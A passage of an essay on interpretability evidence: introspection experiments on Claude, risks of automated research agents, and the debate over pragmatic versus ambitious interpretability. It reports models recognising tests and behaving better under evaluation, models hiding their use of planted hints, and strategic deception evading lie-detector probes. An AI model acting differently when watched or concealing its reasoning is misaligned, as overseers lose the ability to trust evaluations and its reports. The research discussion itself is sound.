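Such graphs show only part of the computation, and the model might have carried the 1 in the rest, so the graph is not decisive by itself. The model's description was also partly right, since it did deal with the last digits separately. But the description would be poor evidence even if it were entirely true. Models learn from text in which people often explain addition by carrying, so a model would probably give this explanation whichever method it used, and the likelihood ratio would be close to 1. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain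 arithmetic by imitating such explanations, but had to learn to do arithmetic without that guide.

People make similar mistakes about themselves. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments in which participants confidently attributed their choices to things that demonstrably had not caused them. So a false explanation doesn't show that a model can never report on its own workings, and researchers have looked for cases where it can.

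Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for a report to demonstrate introspection. The report must be accurate. It must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different report. This dependence must not rely on text the model has already written, because anyone could read that text. Finally, the model must represent the fact that it is in the state before it reports it. Lindsey says his experiments provide only indirect evidence for this last condition.

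To test whether a model's reports about its internal states depend on those states, Lindsey added concepts to the model's activations. He told the model that someone might inject a thought and asked whether it noticed one. In one trial, he added a steering direction for text in capital letters. Claude Opus 4.1 said it noticed a thought and linked it to loudness or shouting. It reported the injection before writing anything that could have revealed the concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best of the models he tested, detected and named the concept in this way about 20 per cent of the time at the most effective layer and strength.

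If a model misses most injected thoughts but rarely reports one that isn't there, a "yes" from it is stronger evidence than a "no". Suppose it reports an injected thought in 20 per cent of the trials that have one and in 1 per cent of those that don't (the second figure is invented). A "yes" then has a likelihood ratio of 20 in favour of an injection. A "no" has a ratio of 0.80/0.99, or about 0.81, so it is only weak evidence against one.

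A model's report about itself can depend on its internal state and still be false. Lindsey put the word "bread" into a model's answer where it made no sense, and the model later called it an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations from before the word appeared, the model accepted the word as its own choice. The experiment is good evidence that the model uses its earlier activations when it reports what it intended. It also shows that someone who can alter those activations can make the model claim an intention it never had.

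Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that the injection experiments show a model monitoring its own states. In Lindsey's design, the only trials with an unusual state were those with an injection, so a model that noticed only that something was odd would give the same answers as one that monitored its states. Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt, rather than an injection, pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported an injection in these trials too, even when the instructions explained the difference. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* reaches a related conclusion, that models detect an injection without access to its content.

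Singh and colleagues couldn't run their test on the models Lindsey used, because only Anthropic has access to those models' activations. Their results therefore count more against the general claim that language models introspect than against the claim about Claude Opus 4.1. Lindsey also found that all his models did better than chance at copying out a sentence while naming a concept he had injected over the same words. A vague sense that something is odd doesn't easily explain that result.

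Other apparent successes at introspection have simpler explanations. In one experiment that Singh and colleagues re-examined, the prompt made a false claim, such as that Rome is the capital of France, and the model had to predict whether it leaned towards that claim or towards the fact it had learned. The labels used to score its predictions came from its own activations and had three possible values. On one set of labels, Llama 3-70B was right 46 per cent of the time, while a classifier that saw only the input vectors for "France" and "Rome", and none of the model's later computation, was right 50 per cent of the time. The model's score is therefore not evidence that it was introspecting, though it may have been.

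*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) recounts a similar case. Models seemed able to report their temperature, a setting that controls how randomly they choose words. But they tended to report a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a "factual" sentence, whatever the setting was. Another model that read the same text could guess the temperature just as well. By contrast, Singh and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model fine-tuned to predict its own behaviour did better than another model given the same information. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the results on privileged access mixed. It also reports that models used hints to the answer that researchers had planted in a question, but acknowledged this in only a minority of their written reasoning.

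A model's account of itself is a reasonable source of hypotheses. It is evidence for a hypothesis only if it changes when the model's internal state changes and is more accurate than what an outsider could infer from the same text.

### Findings by automated researchers

Language models already write most of the labels for sparse autoencoder features, and they have begun to run whole investigations. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team lists the ability to delegate some investigations to AI agents among the field's successes. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) proposes training specialised assistants to interpret models better than people can.

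Agents make it easy to test hypotheses that a person would think too unlikely to bother with, so a larger share of their positive results can be false. Suppose, with invented figures, that a test detects 80 per cent of true hypotheses and wrongly passes 5 per cent of false ones. A person who tests 20 hypotheses, half of them true, can expect 8 true findings and 0.5 false ones, so about 6 per cent of the findings are false. An agent that tests 1,000 hypotheses, a tenth of them true, can expect 80 true findings and 45 false ones, so 36 per cent are false, even though it used the same test just as carefully.

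A reader who sees only the agent's ten most striking results can't make this correction. An agent should therefore report how many hypotheses it tried, and retest the ones that passed on new data. If the errors in the two rounds are independent, the second round leaves about 64 true findings and 2 false ones. The agent then has a smaller share of false findings than the person, and eight times as many true ones. If the errors come from a flaw in the method, repeating the method won't remove them.

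Agents can keep a complete record of what they ran, which few people do. That record is better evidence than the agent's summary, because the summary is a model's account of its own work and could be wrong in the same way as Claude's account of how it adds numbers. Independent confirmation is also harder to get from agents. Ten agents built on one language model may all overlook the same alternative, so their agreement can be little stronger as evidence than one report. Researchers can measure how often an agent is right before relying on it by testing it on networks with a known mechanism, such as those in InterpBench.

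### Internal evidence before a release

In 2025, Anthropic used evidence from inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it audited the model before release. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0 per cent. The researchers thought this happened because the model had become much better at recognising tests and choosing the most ethical action in them.

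To check, they made a steering direction for awareness of being tested and subtracted it from the model's activations. The rate rose to roughly 8 per cent. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and directions from sparse autoencoders did no better. The DeepMind team regards the case as a success for interpretability, but says that steering only partly solved the problem and that the researchers had a very incomplete understanding of what was happening in the model.

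The team also names the main difficulty, which is showing that the behaviour changed because the model was less aware of the test, and not as a side effect of the intervention. Qwen3 complied twice as often when Abdelnabi and Salem weakened a similar pattern, and their result is ambiguous in the same way. One check is to steer with other directions of the same size and see whether the rate rises anyway. Another is to see whether the steered model behaves differently on tasks that nobody would mistake for a test, where removing test awareness should make little difference.

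How much the doubt matters depends on which claim the developer wants to accept. The evidence is fairly good that the score of 0 per cent did not prove the model safe. It is much weaker for the claim that the model would misbehave 8 per cent of the time in similar situations in real use, because steering may have removed only part of the awareness or caused some of the misbehaviour itself.

The threshold for evidence of danger is also lower. If wrongly dismissing a danger does 99 times as much harm as wrongly believing in it, the developer should act on the danger at any probability above 1 per cent. An intervention experiment can easily meet that standard even if a side effect might explain its result. If the rate had stayed at 0 per cent after steering, the same experiment would have fallen far short of the 99 per cent probability needed to rely on the model's safety, because the steering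 might not have worked.

### Usefulness or full understanding

The DeepMind team uses the Sonnet case to argue that interpretability researchers should change their aims. Its members had been trying to reverse-engineer networks completely, and were disappointed by their own and others' progress. They now want researchers to pick a goal that matters for the safety of much more capable AI, find a task on today's models that stands in for it (a proxy task), and try simple methods on that task before complicated ones.

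Their own work on sparse autoencoders is one of their reasons. For much of 2024 they measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder reconstructed a model's activations with few features. The scores improved, but the team couldn't say what a smaller error meant for understanding the model. They learned more by testing the prediction that, if the features were the right units, a probe built from a few of them would work better on new kinds of data. It mostly didn't. They still think autoencoders are useful for discovering things nobody was looking for.

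Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, argues the opposite in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), speaking for himself. He compares testing a model from outside to debugging a program by printing a few values, and fully understanding it to using a debugger, which immediately shows how many of one's assumptions were wrong. He also argues that a safety method is more likely to keep working on future models, or at least to show warning signs before it fails, if people know why it works.

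Gao also points to progress. The Mary and John circuit has 26 heads of 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels, and leaves out the MLPs. His team has explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. They also used a stricter ablation, which replaces everything outside the circuit with its average over general text instead of over similar sentences. But the team trained new models designed to have simple circuits, so the comparison is partly between models, not just explanations. Gao thinks the approach could extend to existing models. He also says that every current explanation scores zero on the strictest measures anyone has devised.

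A sceptic replied under Gao's post that full understanding is impossible, because a network absorbs more detail about the world than a person can hold. Looking up only the detail relevant to each question doesn't help, because one would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network changes the answer. Self-repair and heads that work against the right answer make even approximate arguments hard. Another commenter defended Gao, arguing that pragmatic methods usually find a warning signal and then optimise against it, which teaches a model to hide the signal. Someone who understood the cause of the problem could correct it directly.

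In the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one critic doubted that researchers make important discoveries by starting from a use and working backwards, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin planning that way. Others answered that most progress comes from modest improvements. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, objects that researchers who judge their tools by a practical score neglect understanding.

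The two camps partly agree. The DeepMind team wants some ambitious work to continue and counts a successful prediction about a mechanism as a proxy task, and Gao also wants measurable progress. But the DeepMind team would judge ambitious work by what it achieves on tasks, while Gao would judge it by how strict a test of faithfulness its explanations can pass.

Task results are usually the better evidence for a decision about a current model. If a probe has reliably caught deception in a fair sample of the conversations it will monitor, a developer can rely on it there without accepting any claim about the mechanism. The DeepMind team warns that proxies can mislead, citing a lie detector that catches only models that openly admit to lying. It would score very well on a test made of such cases but miss a model that deceives strategically. Gao's argument is strongest for a strategically deceptive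 model, which may be unlike anything in the available tasks. But to support releasing such a model, an explanation would have to rule out other ways the model could produce the same deception, and no published explanation of a large language model has come close to that.
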